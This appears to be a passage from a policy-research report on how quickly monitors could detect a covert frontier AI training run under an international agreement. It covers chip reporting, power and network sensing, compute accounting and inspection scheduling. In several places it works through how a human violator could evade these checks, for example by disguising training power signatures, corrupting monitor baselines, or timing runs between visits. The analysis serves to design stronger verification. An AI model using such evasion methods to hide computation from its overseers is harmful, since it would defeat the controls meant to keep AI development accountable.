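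The rules also have to cover repeated silences. With weekly reports and a 14-day grace period, a chip could report once every 21 days without being in breach. An operator could disconnect a cluster, train for almost three weeks, pause to let the chips report, and start again. The parties could prevent this by limiting total silent days per quarter. They could also require each attestation to include a running count of all operations the chip has performed. The count would jump if the chip had been used heavily during a silent period, although monitors would still have to find out what it had been used for.

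### Telling diversion from innocent silence

Suppose the agreement covers five million chips and 1% of them are offline for innocent reasons on any given day. The 1% is an assumption, chosen because it comes to 50,000 chips, the number in the reference run. If the violator's cluster also went silent, the number of silent chips would double, but monitors who looked only at the total would see an increase that could have many causes.

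A grace period helps because most outages end, while a diverted cluster stays silent. If outages last two days on average and are equally likely to end at any moment, the number of chips that have been silent for more than g days because of an outage is 50,000 × e^(−g/2).

| Grace period | Innocent chips past it at any time |
|---|---|
| None | 50,000 |
| 1 day | 30,000 |
| 3 days | 11,000 |
| 7 days | 1,500 |
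| 14 days | 46 |

On these assumptions, a 14-day grace period removes nearly all false alarms, while a 3-day one leaves 11,000 chips to explain. Some real outages would probably last longer. If a tenth of the silent chips were broken and waited an average of 30 days for repair, about 3,200 innocent chips would be past the 14-day limit, and about 2,000 would be past a 28-day limit. Having operators declare broken chips and keep them for inspection would make more sense than lengthening the grace period for everyone. A violator could declare 50,000 working chips broken, but would then have to show them to an inspector.

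Monitors can distinguish the two cases much sooner if they group silent chips by site, owner and time. A site with 50,000 chips would normally have about 500 offline. If chips failed independently, that number would rarely vary by more than about 50, and 5,000 silent chips would stand out on the first day. But one cut cable can disconnect a whole building, so a cluster of silent chips shows only that they have a common cause. Monitors can check for a cable fault because it affects all the equipment in the building, the network company can confirm it, and the chips come back together when it ends.

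A careful violator would take some chips from many sites rather than empty one. Taking 500 chips from each of 100 sites would double the number of silent chips at each, which might look like an unusual number of failures that week to someone checking a single site. Grouping silent chips by owner or country would show that the number rose at many sites in the same week, and that one company or government controlled them all.

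The violator could also remove chips slowly. If 50,000 chips are offline at any time, each for two days on average, about 25,000 fall silent every day, so 500 more would be hard to notice. But those 500 would never come back. With weekly reports and a 14-day grace period, the first of them would be overdue by day 21, and the overdue total would then grow by 500 a day. Collecting the whole cluster at that rate would take 100 days, so the enquiry could start before training begins.

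Grouping silent chips by owner or site allows the parties to set two grace periods. A single chip might have 14 days, while a group of more than 1,000 would have one day. With daily reports and a 7-day enquiry, the worst-case latency for the reference cluster would fall to nine days, or 16% of the run. However, monitors would have to open an enquiry after every long outage. If there were 100 large sites and each lost its connection for more than a day once every two years, that would mean about one enquiry a week, which seems manageable.

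Reporting rules cannot detect the use of chips outside the system, because those chips are not expected to report. If governments failed to trace 1.5% of five million chips, as the AI Futures Project's estimate implies, 75,000 would be missing from the system, more than the reference run needs. Many older chips also could not produce secure attestations, and replacing or retrofitting them would take time.

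### Shavit's sampling scheme

Yonadav Shavit proposed an early and detailed scheme for stored logs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory, which an inspector could retrieve later. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove how they produced those weights. Governments would also monitor the chip supply chain to prevent anyone from building up a large stock of untracked chips.

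Inspectors don't have to read every log. If a fraction f of the chips took part in a forbidden run, the chance that a randomly chosen chip did not is 1−f. The chance that n chips chosen this way include at least one that did is

1−(1−f)^n

The reference run uses 1% of five million chips, so 69 samples give a 50% chance of catching it and 230 give a 90% chance, the level that nuclear inspectors use for high assurance. Inspectors would need the same 230 samples if there were fifty million chips and the run used 500,000, because the chance depends on the fraction of chips the run uses. A smaller run that just reached 10^24 FLOP in 58 days would need only 500 of the five million chips, and inspectors would have to sample about 23,000 for the same 90% chance.

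Spreading the run over more chips doesn't help the violator here. If 200,000 chips each spent a quarter of their time on it, f would rise to 4%, and 57 samples would be enough, as long as the logs went back far enough to include the forbidden work. But the formula assumes that inspectors choose at random from all chips and recognise every log that shows forbidden work. If they recognised only half, they would need about twice as many samples.

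How soon inspectors can detect a run depends on when they read the logs. Reading 230 logs on one day each month could give the violator almost 30 days before the first reading. With about the same amount of work, inspectors could read eight logs a day and have a 50% chance of catching the run by day 9 and a 90% chance by day 29. The violator would then have no quiet period to exploit, though a log read on the first day or two might not contain a snapshot yet. The analysis and the decision would add time to these figures.

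Later work has kept much of this scheme but relies less on the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which a data center registers everything its chips do and then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. To test the register, the verifier repeats parts of the declared work in a separate data center that both sides trust. The accounting has to be precise, because 1% of the time of five million chips is enough to hide the reference run.

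Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, including on-chip features, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. They think on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margins of error, but note that these features face severe security problems, including untrusted suppliers, and that insecure chips may need replacing. Devices outside the chip, such as network taps and power sensors, could be easier to add to existing hardware. Without much more research, both on-chip and off-chip layers will probably remain possible to evade.

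### What existed by December 2026

The systems closest to use in 2026 were meant to stop smuggling, not to verify limits on training. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had already concluded in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that checking a chip's location by its response time looked feasible and fairly cheap using software alone. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* adds that these checks give near-real-time information, whereas on-site inspections are effective but too expensive to do routinely.

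CSET's October report reached a similar view. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, says in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that the team judged five kinds of method by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only response-time checks and physical inspections passed. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than response-time checks did. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicions, and stresses that response-time checks have serious limitations. The simulations measured the cost of detecting smuggled chips, not how many days detection takes.

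Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service, which is already in use, runs a program on the customer's computers that, according to NVIDIA, streams data about the chips to the cloud and uses cryptography to check their integrity. The service checks whether chips are in authorised places partly by measuring communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the service. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the service already monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will continue to check customers' sites in person.

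Because the data arrives continuously, the reporting interval is close to zero. The other two terms in the latency formula are missing. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not given a start date, a list of covered chips or a penalty for operators who refuse. NVIDIA's *release notes* mention that the program now reports how often it checks the chips, but this doesn't establish how long a chip may stay silent before it counts as a breach. Attestation also works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so an older chip such as the H100 can send data but can't prove that the data is genuine.

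The Chip Security Act would require some kind of verification for advanced AI chips exported from the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). That month the chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, removing the last obstacle to its inclusion (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The Act was not yet law on 5 December.

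The version of the bill offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), sets no reporting interval. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be periodic audits, periodic attestations by a trusted company, response-time checks or something else. The department could also require a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination, but only after a "reasonable time" for verification or repair, a grace period whose length the amendment does not specify. If the bill passed in this form in December 2026, the reporting interval and the grace period might not be known until the final rule a year later.

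The choice of reporting mechanism would affect detection latency as much as the reporting interval and the permitted silence. The bill's strictest option would have a chip signal its location when it comes online, according to Newsroom America. If that were the only required signal, a chip that stayed on throughout the reference run would report once, at the start. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, stresses that location data would go to companies, which would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This protects privacy, but it means the government's enquiry can't begin until a company has done its own investigation.

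Huizenga's text also states that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch or any other mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, which seems to leave out expiring licences. The text does not apply to chips inside the United States. A treaty partner would want reports from those chips too, and would need them to go to a verifier that both countries trusted.

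## Watching power and network traffic at declared sites

At a declared site, monitors can install their own sensors on power cables and network links and take readings continuously, so they don't have to rely on data from the chips themselves. Most of the delay then comes from working out whether the readings mean that someone is training a model.

### What training looks like from outside the chip

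In each training step, the chip runs data through the model, works backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and then changes the parameters (the optimizer update). Serving a model to users, or inference, needs only the first of these stages. The chip processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), which keeps its arithmetic units busy, and then generates the answer one token at a time (decode), which is usually limited by memory speed.

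A probe around a chip's power cable can pick up differences in supply current between training and other work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one to the supply of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Software trained on the recordings distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power during the optimizer update, probably because the update moves a lot of data but does little arithmetic. Chips also measure their own power, but the operator controls the software that reports those readings and could forge them.

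A meter on a whole building can't track each chip, but the thousands of chips in a large training run change their power draw together. About once a second, they switch from computing to exchanging results, and their power draw drops by roughly 30% during the exchange. Chips that serve customers start and finish requests at different times, so their combined power draw has no regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated both kinds of work and found that a meter could detect the training pattern if it took at least two readings a second and averaged each over half a second or less. A meter that averaged over a full second missed about two-thirds of the training.

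Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, but buildings and cooling systems warm and cool slowly. A heat sensor, such as a thermal camera on a satellite, can therefore show how heavily a site is being used but not this one-second rhythm.

Network traffic differs even more. A server that generates 10,000 tokens a second sends out only about 40 kilobytes of text per second. In ordinary training, the chips must combine their corrections to every parameter at each step, which means about 200 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links within each group but very slow links to the rest of the site, enough for text but not for training traffic. This would hinder a forbidden run as well as expose it, although training methods that need little communication would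 make the limit less effective.

### An experiment that learned only permitted work

Gargiulo and Kulp's software learned from examples of training, so it may miss training that looks unlike those examples. Detection fell to between 48% and 88% for the hardest disguise they tried, but adding a separate test for the optimizer update raised it to at least 98%. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried a method in November that instead learns what the operator is allowed to do and flags everything else.

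Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model (168 million parameters). The declared work was prefill, decode and idling. The software cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 measures that don't depend on the current's overall strength. Kimpson fitted an isolation forest to the declared windows alone. This method splits the data at random many times and counts how many splits it takes to separate each window from the others. Unusual windows take fewer splits to separate and get higher scores. Kimpson used further recordings of declared work to set the threshold, choosing the score that 5% of their windows exceeded.

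Although the model had never seen any training, it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained it, including those in which Kimpson had disguised it. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor over a day of recordings, with a new window starting every second and an alarm whenever three of five consecutive windows were flagged. The day included 188 complete episodes of training hidden in declared serving, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor found all 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. (In 47 episodes an alarm was already on when the training began, so the median comes from the others.)

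The detection results are impressive, but the false-alarm result is much weaker than it sounds, because the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours. The only alarm came while the chip was idle. There were none during the 28 minutes of serving, but that is too short a test to rule out a true rate of up to 6.3 alarms an hour. An alarm also means only that the chip's activity differs from the baseline recordings. When the chip ran ordinary non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, and its scores could not be used to distinguish these programs from training.

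The method depends heavily on the baseline. When Kimpson left idling out of it, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle. Inspectors would notice that immediately, but they might never notice a corrupted baseline. If the operator trains a model while inspectors are recording the declared work, the software can learn to treat training as normal or set its threshold too high. In one test, including about 5% training in the recordings used to set the threshold hid one of the disguised runs completely. Declared work set off no extra alarms, so the monitor seemed to be working well.

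An honest mistake can have a similar effect. One version of the monitor had idling in the recordings used to set its threshold but not in the data it learned from, and it missed all 188 episodes. Inspectors can check for this fault by running known training on the chip. The sound monitor flagged all of that training, while the faulty one flagged 0.17%. But this check would not have exposed the corrupted threshold, which still caught more than 99% of undisguised training. It therefore seems essential that inspectors control the chip while they record the baseline. They would also have to record on several days, because a monitor with a short baseline from a single session flagged 29% of ordinary serving on other days.

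### Why fewer false alarms mean a longer delay

Requiring three flags in five windows trades a little speed for fewer false alarms. Engineers often make this trade with a procedure called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which adds up weak evidence until the total passes a threshold. After each reading, the monitor updates a score S:

new S = max(0, old S + x − k)

Here x is how far the reading is above normal, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. During permitted work, x is usually smaller than k, so the score S keeps falling back to zero. A violation makes x larger than k on average, so S climbs, and the monitor raises an alarm when S passes a threshold h.

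With k = 0.5, for example, readings of 0.3, 1.4, 0.2, 1.6 and 1.2 give scores of 0, 0.9, 0.6, 1.7 and 2.4. None of these readings is unusual by itself, but with h = 2, the fifth would set off the alarm.

Suppose a site produces one reading every five minutes. Innocent readings average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, a violation raises the average to 1, and the readings are independent. A standard approximation then gives these averages for k = 0.5:

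| Threshold h | Time between false alarms | Delay in detecting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 hours | 32 minutes |
| 5 | 3 days | 52 minutes |
| 10 | 16 months | 1 hour 42 minutes |
| 15 | 200 years | 2 hours 32 minutes |

Raising the threshold always delays detection, because the score has further to climb. But the delay grows only in proportion to the threshold, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially, because the score tends to fall when there is no covert run. For a run that lasts 58 days, the reduction in false alarms is well worth the added delay.

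Detection takes longer when the signal is weaker. If the violation raised the average reading by 0.5 instead of 1, detection would take nearly six hours instead of under two with false alarms still 16 months apart, even if k were adjusted for the smaller increase. A high threshold can also miss a violation that ends too soon. *Conditional Calibration Contracts under Coupled Load* (2026) applied CUSUM to a different monitoring problem and found that raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 eliminated all five false alarms, but increased the median delay from 6.2 to 8.4 seconds and reduced detections from 30 out of 40 to 13.

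### From one chip to 100,000

If each chip at a site with 100,000 GPUs raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the site would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, too many to investigate one by one.

The true rate is hard to estimate from a single alarm, though. At 95% confidence, one alarm in 8.8 hours is compatible with anything from one every two weeks to one every hour and a half. For the whole site, that means between 300 and 63,000 alarms an hour. This range applies mostly to idle chips, and the rate on busy ones could be higher.

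Monitors could count alarms across the site instead of investigating each one. If false alarms are independent, 11,000 an hour is about 190 a minute, and the count would rarely differ from that by more than 40. If the reference run started on half the chips and the sensors worked as well as they did in Kimpson's experiment, about 50,000 chips would trigger alarms within seconds, and the jump in the first minute's count would be unmistakable.

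A better disguise might raise the alarm rate on those 50,000 chips only slightly. Monitors would then have to keep counting until the excess stood out from chance. A cautious standard is five standard deviations, which takes

hours needed = 25 × normal alarms per hour / (extra alarms per hour)²

| Rise in the alarm rate on the 50,000 chips | Extra alarms per hour | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,700 | 32 seconds |
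| 10% | 570 | 53 minutes |
| 1% | 57 | 3.7 days |

A signal ten times weaker takes a hundred times as long to detect. 3.7 days is still only 6% of the reference run, but I don't expect the last row to hold in practice, because it assumes that the normal rate never drifts by even half a percent. In Kimpson's recordings, the model flagged 0.1% of idle windows on one day and 9% on the next. A software update might shift the rate on every chip at once, and counting for longer would not distinguish that shift from a weak violation.

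A building's power meter already combines the power use of all its chips, so monitors only need to combine readings over time. In their simulations, Kimpson and colleagues scored five-minute windows and accepted a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, or about three a day. This caught at least 96% of undisguised training. To combine the windows, they converted each score into a multiplier that averages 1 during innocent work, and multiplied these together as readings arrived. The product grows after suspicious windows, shrinks after ordinary ones, and triggers an alarm when it passes 1,000. If the windows are independent, an innocent site has at most a one in 1,000 chance of triggering an alarm, however long it is monitored. Two windows of the strongest possible evidence are enough to trigger one, so the alarm could come after ten minutes.

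Disguised runs took longer to detect. The most effective disguise in the simulations hid up to 73% of individual windows, but the combined test caught 44% of these runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Most of the rest would have escaped this test however long it ran. In small-scale training, the disguise required 93% more computation to produce an equally good model. With that much extra computation, the reference run would last 112 days instead of 58.

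### Recomputing a sample of the work

Power readings show how a chip is working. To check what it is working on, monitors could record the data that passes between machines and repeat some of the computation. Naci Cankaya's working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, describes a design for states that don't trust each other:

1. Simple devices called network taps copy the traffic to and from the AI servers.
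2. Each tap calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The inspectors receive only the signed hashes, while the operator stores the data.
3. The inspectors later choose hashes at random, and the operator must load the matching data into a sealed computing environment inside the facility. Altered data would no longer fit its hash.
4. The environment repeats the declared computation, compares the results and releases only the information that both sides agreed to share.

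The operator has to commit to a complete record before knowing which parts the inspectors will check.

How early network monitoring could expose a covert run depends on where the taps are. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tap on every link between the data center and the outside world. These taps make it harder to get the results of hidden training out of the building, but they don't directly prevent the training, so they might record nothing unusual until the run was over. Additional taps on the network between the chips could capture the data used in training while the run was still going.

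If half the chips at a site were doing the reference run while the operator claimed they were serving customers, about half the records would be false. Seven random checks would have a 99% chance of including at least one false record, and would take seven hours at one check an hour. If the run occupied only 1% of the chips, the inspectors would need 230 checks for a 90% chance, as in Shavit's scheme. At the same rate, those checks would take nearly ten days.

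Recomputation produces false alarms too, because different chips can round the same calculation differently. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, about 1% of recomputed outputs differ for innocent reasons in current prototypes. Inspectors therefore have to judge by the number of mismatches. In 1,000 checks, an honest operator would have about 10 mismatches and rarely more than 20. An operator who had falsified 5% of the records would have about 60, if every false record produced a mismatch. At one check a minute, 1,000 checks take about 17 hours.

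Recomputation would also make electricity readings more useful. Every operation uses energy, so a site's total consumption should limit how much computing it could have done, but only loosely, because the energy per operation varies a lot with the kind of arithmetic and the numbers involved. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this variation on Nvidia A100 chips. They calculated that, in the worst case, inspectors with only a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of a chip's capacity for its declared kind of arithmetic. (The figure can exceed 100% because other kinds run faster.) It fell to 5.9% when inspectors could also repeat the declared work under known operating conditions and other restrictions applied.

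### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting applies the same check to a whole company by calculating how much capacity is left over after every declared job. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly any limit on AI development short of switching off the chips depends on such accounting, because a violator could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody was checking.

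*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. Dean and Larsen designed it for companies that want to prove they are slowing down, but states could use the same procedure in an agreement. A company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time, the person responsible and, depending on the job, the model or the code and data. It converts the different chips into a common unit, sorts the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable, and estimates how much capacity stood idle. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them. In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing on making AI more capable and 19% on serving customers, while 7% is idle. A violator could report busy chips as idle, but power sensors should expose that quickly.

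Dean and Larsen argue that the basic procedure would not withstand a company under strong pressure to cheat, but that further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%. In an accompanying post, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal, so the 6% is best treated as a rough estimate. The table shows what a violator could do by using the whole margin for training at 40% utilisation.

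| H100-equivalents in the accounts | Chips within a 6% error | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6,000 | 5 days | 16 months |
| 830,000 | 50,000 | 14 hours | 58 days |
| 5 million | 300,000 | 2 hours | 10 days |

Accounts this accurate could rule out the reference run at a single site with 100,000 chips. Across five million chips, six clusters large enough for that run could go undetected at the same time. The accounts could not be used to enforce the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP at any of these sizes.

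Reporting every two weeks would also add delay. At worst, the first report to cover the reference run would come on day 14, when the run was 24% complete and the audit had yet to start. An agreement could require daily logs, but auditors would still need time to check how the company had classified its jobs.

### How soon monitors could use these methods

Basic compute accounting could probably start first, because it needs logging software and auditors but no new hardware. The measures needed to reduce the error to 6% would take longer.

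Probes that measure electric current are already on sale, but the two experiments with them each tested only one chip at a time. Monitors would need access to the racks and would have to protect the probes from tampering. For a company that serves many models, they would also need a baseline covering many more kinds of work than Kimpson's three. A facility meter is easier to install, but the evidence for it comes from simulated data, and Kimpson and colleagues had no measured traces to check their model of inference against. A battery between the chips and the meter could also smooth out the rhythm in the power draw, and monitors would then need a meter between the battery and the chips.

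Network taps with recomputation are mostly still designs and prototypes. In a draft, Cankaya aims for a system that monitors could add to existing data centers within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the hardware's cost and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya has since called the draft outdated, partly because zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a computation was correct without revealing the data, now look practical sooner than expected. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* includes a guess that governments might need around a year to put measures like these in place.

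David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judged on 1 December in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training signed now would therefore probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on other means, such as inspectors and satellites, until the tools were good enough for the data centers to restart.

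## Scheduling inspections against a run that can pause

To rely on inspections of declared sites, the parties would first have to agree on how often inspectors may visit, how much warning they must give and what they may examine. Warning and access matter as much as frequency, because an operator can stop a training run before a visit and resume it afterwards.

### Fixed and random visits

If inspectors visit a declared site every 90 days, a violator who starts the reference run just after a visit will finish 32 days before the next one, so no visit will fall during the run. A violator who knows the dates has no reason to start on a random day, which would give a 64% chance of a visit during the run.

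Inspectors could instead draw lots every morning, so that a visit is equally likely on any day. If visits are m days apart on average, the chance of at least one during the run is

1 − e^(−58/m)

Starting just after a visit doesn't help the violator here, because inspectors are as likely to return the next day as on any other.

A visit near the end of the run may still be too late. In the earlier example, a finding came 25 days after the inspectors arrived, so they would have to arrive within the first 33 days of the run. The table assumes that the violator starts just after a visit and trains without pausing.

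| Schedule | Visits a year | Chance of a visit during the run | Chance of a visit in the first 33 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, every 90 days | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Random, 90 days apart on average | 4 | 48% | 31% |
| Fixed, every 30 days | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Random, 30 days apart on average | 12 | 86% | 67% |
| Random, 19 days apart on average | 19 | 95% | 82% |

Random inspection dates are clearly better than fixed ones at four visits a year, but fixed dates are better at twelve, because random dates sometimes leave long gaps. When random visits are 30 days apart on average, about one gap in seven is longer than 58 days. Random visits would have to be 11 days apart on average, or 33 a year, to give a 95% chance of a visit in the first 33 days.

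One compromise is to visit once a month on a random day. But if inspectors come on the first day of a 30-day month, the violator knows they won't return for at least 30 days. A run that starts then has a 93% chance of overlapping with a visit, but only a 10% chance of doing so in its first 33 days. A patient violator would therefore wait for a month when the visit comes early before starting the run.

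### When inspectors arrive and miss the run

These figures assume that inspectors always recognise the run, but chips training a model look much like chips serving customers. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips with activity logs to detect unauthorised training.

If each visit has an independent probability d of recognising the run, the chance that random visits detect it becomes 1 − e^(−58d/m). When d is 50%, this chance falls from 48% to 28% for visits 90 days apart on average, from 86% to 62% for 30 days, and from 95% to 78% for 19 days. Halving d has the same effect as halving the number of visits, so inspectors would have to come about every ten days to get back to 95%.

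More visits help much less if inspections tend to miss a run for the same reason. A disguise that fools one team will probably fool a second team that makes the same checks. If half of violators had a disguise that always worked, no number of visits could raise the overall chance of detection above 50%. Inspectors would then gain more from varying their methods than from visiting more often.

### Dresher's inspection game

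Inspection games are mathematical models in which inspectors choose when to visit and a violator chooses when to cheat, each anticipating the other. According to *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), the first in the open literature was probably Dresher's, published in 1962, whose suggested uses included verifying a nuclear test ban.

In Dresher's game, inspectors spread a limited number of visits over a larger number of periods. The violator can count the visits and may cheat once. Inspectors catch the violation only if they visit in the same period. They score +1 if they catch it, −1 if they miss it and 0 if the violator never cheats.

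The simplest case has two periods and one visit. If the violator knows the date, it cheats in the other period and always succeeds, so the inspectors score −1. Suppose instead that they visit in the first period with probability p.

- If the violator cheats in the first period, the inspectors score +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, an average of 2p − 1.
- If the violator waits, there is a probability p that the inspectors use their only visit, after which it can cheat safely and they score −1. Otherwise the visit is still to come, the violator stays honest and they score 0. The average is −p.

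The inspectors do best when these averages are equal, which happens at p = 1/3 and gives a score of −1/3. The violator's best strategy is also random, cheating in the first period one time in three. When both sides play this way, the violator cheats successfully in four cases out of nine, gets caught in one and never cheats in the other four. Randomising a single visit therefore cuts the violator's success rate from 100% to 44%, mostly through deterrence. Inspectors should save the visit for the second period two times in three, because a visit deters cheating only until it is used.

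von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a general solution. A year has room for about six runs of 58 days, so the table uses six periods. With a timetable known in advance, the score would be −1 in every row.

| Visits available | Chance of using one in the first period | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | −0.71 |
| 2 | 27% | −0.45 |
| 3 | 38% | −0.24 |
| 4 | 46% | −0.09 |
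| 5 | 49% | −0.02 |

The best probability of inspecting in each period depends only on how many periods and visits remain, and on how the penalty for a caught violation compares with the gain from a successful one. Inspectors don't need to know whether the violator has already succeeded. von Stengel also shows that if inspectors can commit to these probabilities in advance, the violator's best response is to comply as long as any visits remain. An agreement could make this commitment by publishing the probabilities and keeping secret which periods are drawn for inspection.

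### The 1963 dispute over a yearly quota

Negotiators have fought over how many visits inspectors get. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. An inspection might settle a doubtful case, but it also gave the visitors a chance to spy. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

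A quota limits detection when there are more suspicious cases than inspections. Suppose satellites pick out a number of equally suspicious buildings, one of which holds the reference run. The table shows the chance that inspectors visit the right one within the year's quota. The last column matches the MIRI draft's yearly limit for each country.

| Suspicious sites | 3 inspections | 7 inspections | 20 inspections |
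|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| 30 | 10% | 23% | 67% |
| 100 | 3% | 7% | 20% |

A quota also affects how soon inspectors reach the right site. If they spread 20 inspections evenly over the year, they make about three during the run and have a 10% chance of finding it among 30 sites. If they make all 20 at once, they have a 67% chance of finding it within days but no inspections left for the rest of the year. If the quota renews every January, a violator who sees the last inspection in September has time to complete the reference run before inspectors can return.

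Counting only inspections of sites that turn out to be innocent against the quota would ease this problem, though a party with many innocent sites might object. Better evidence would help more. If satellite analysts could rule out 20 of the 30 sites, evenly paced inspections would have a 30% chance of reaching the right one during the run under the same quota.

### How many days randomising saves

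In Dresher's game, a violation leaves no trace once its period is over. If the evidence lasts, a later visit can still expose the violation, and inspectors may care most about how long detection takes. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish "playing for time", where the aim is to detect a violation as early as possible, from "critical time", where the aim is to detect it before a deadline.

Suppose a 90-day period ends with a check that always detects a violation, and inspectors can make one additional visit before then. If the violator knows the date of that visit, the inspectors' best choice is day 45. A run that starts on day 0 or just after the visit then goes undetected for 45 days.

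In 1982 Diamond solved the case in which the violator can't tell whether the visit has taken place. The inspectors choose their odds so that the violator gains nothing by waiting. Suppose the violator considers putting off the start from day t to the next day. Waiting usually costs it a day of undetected training. But if the inspectors happen to come on day t, the violator avoids the visit and has until the final check, a gain of about 90 − t days. The two effects cancel if the chance of a visit on day t is

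1/(90 − t)

The daily chance of a visit starts at about 1% and rises until day 57, when the chances add up to 100%. The violation then lasts an average of 90/e days, or about 33, before detection. Randomising shortens detection by 12 days without adding a visit. To draw a date with these odds, inspectors can pick a random number u between 0 and 1 and visit on day 90 × (1 − e^(−u)).

The saving is similar with more visits:

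| Visits before the final check | Average delay, evenly spaced visits | Average delay, hidden random visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 days | 33 days |
| 2 | 30 days | 19 days |
| 3 | 22.5 days | 13.5 days |

With many visits, hiding them from the operator roughly halves the average delay. But the operator will notice inspectors at the gate, so the last column applies mainly to remote checks, such as reading stored camera footage or sensor data at random times. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) studies visits that the violator can see. If these visits never fail, even spacing is the best choice, and random dates with the same average spacing do no better.

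Secrecy helps less when a visit can miss the violation. If a visible visit has only a 50% chance of recognising the violation, the best date moves from day 45 to day 30, and the average delay rises to 60 days. For a hidden visit with the same failure rate, the formula in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) gives an average delay of about 55 days, so secrecy saves five days instead of 12. False alarms matter less. With a hidden visit that never misses a violation, a 5% false alarm rate adds less than half a day to the average delay, although someone still has to investigate the alarms.

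The Avenhaus-Canty model also gives a condition for deterrence. If there are no false alarms, a potential violator should comply when the penalty for getting caught is greater than the gain from training undetected for the average delay. Suppose the penalty cancels out the benefit of 50 days of undetected training. One reliable visible visit in 90 days is then enough to deter a violation, because the average delay is 45 days. If the visit fails to detect the run half the time, the average delay rises to 60 days, which is too long to deter it.

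A short average delay does not guarantee that inspectors will catch the reference run before it ends. Under Diamond's odds, if a violator starts just before day 32, there is a 44% chance that the only visit has already happened, in which case the 58-day run will finish just before the final check. A fixed visit on day 45 has a longer average delay but leaves no gap longer than 45 days, so it would catch every such run. If inspectors know how long a violation takes, they should first make sure that no gap is long enough to fit it, and randomise only if they can't.

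This advice works only if the violator cannot hide the run on the day of a visit. The nuclear models rest on a similar assumption, which is reasonable because plutonium removed from a store is still missing when inspectors arrive, but a training run is easier to hide.

### What it costs to pause a run

Developers regularly save checkpoints, copies of a partly trained model from which they can resume training. They do this mainly because hardware fails, but a violator can also use checkpoints to pause a run on purpose.

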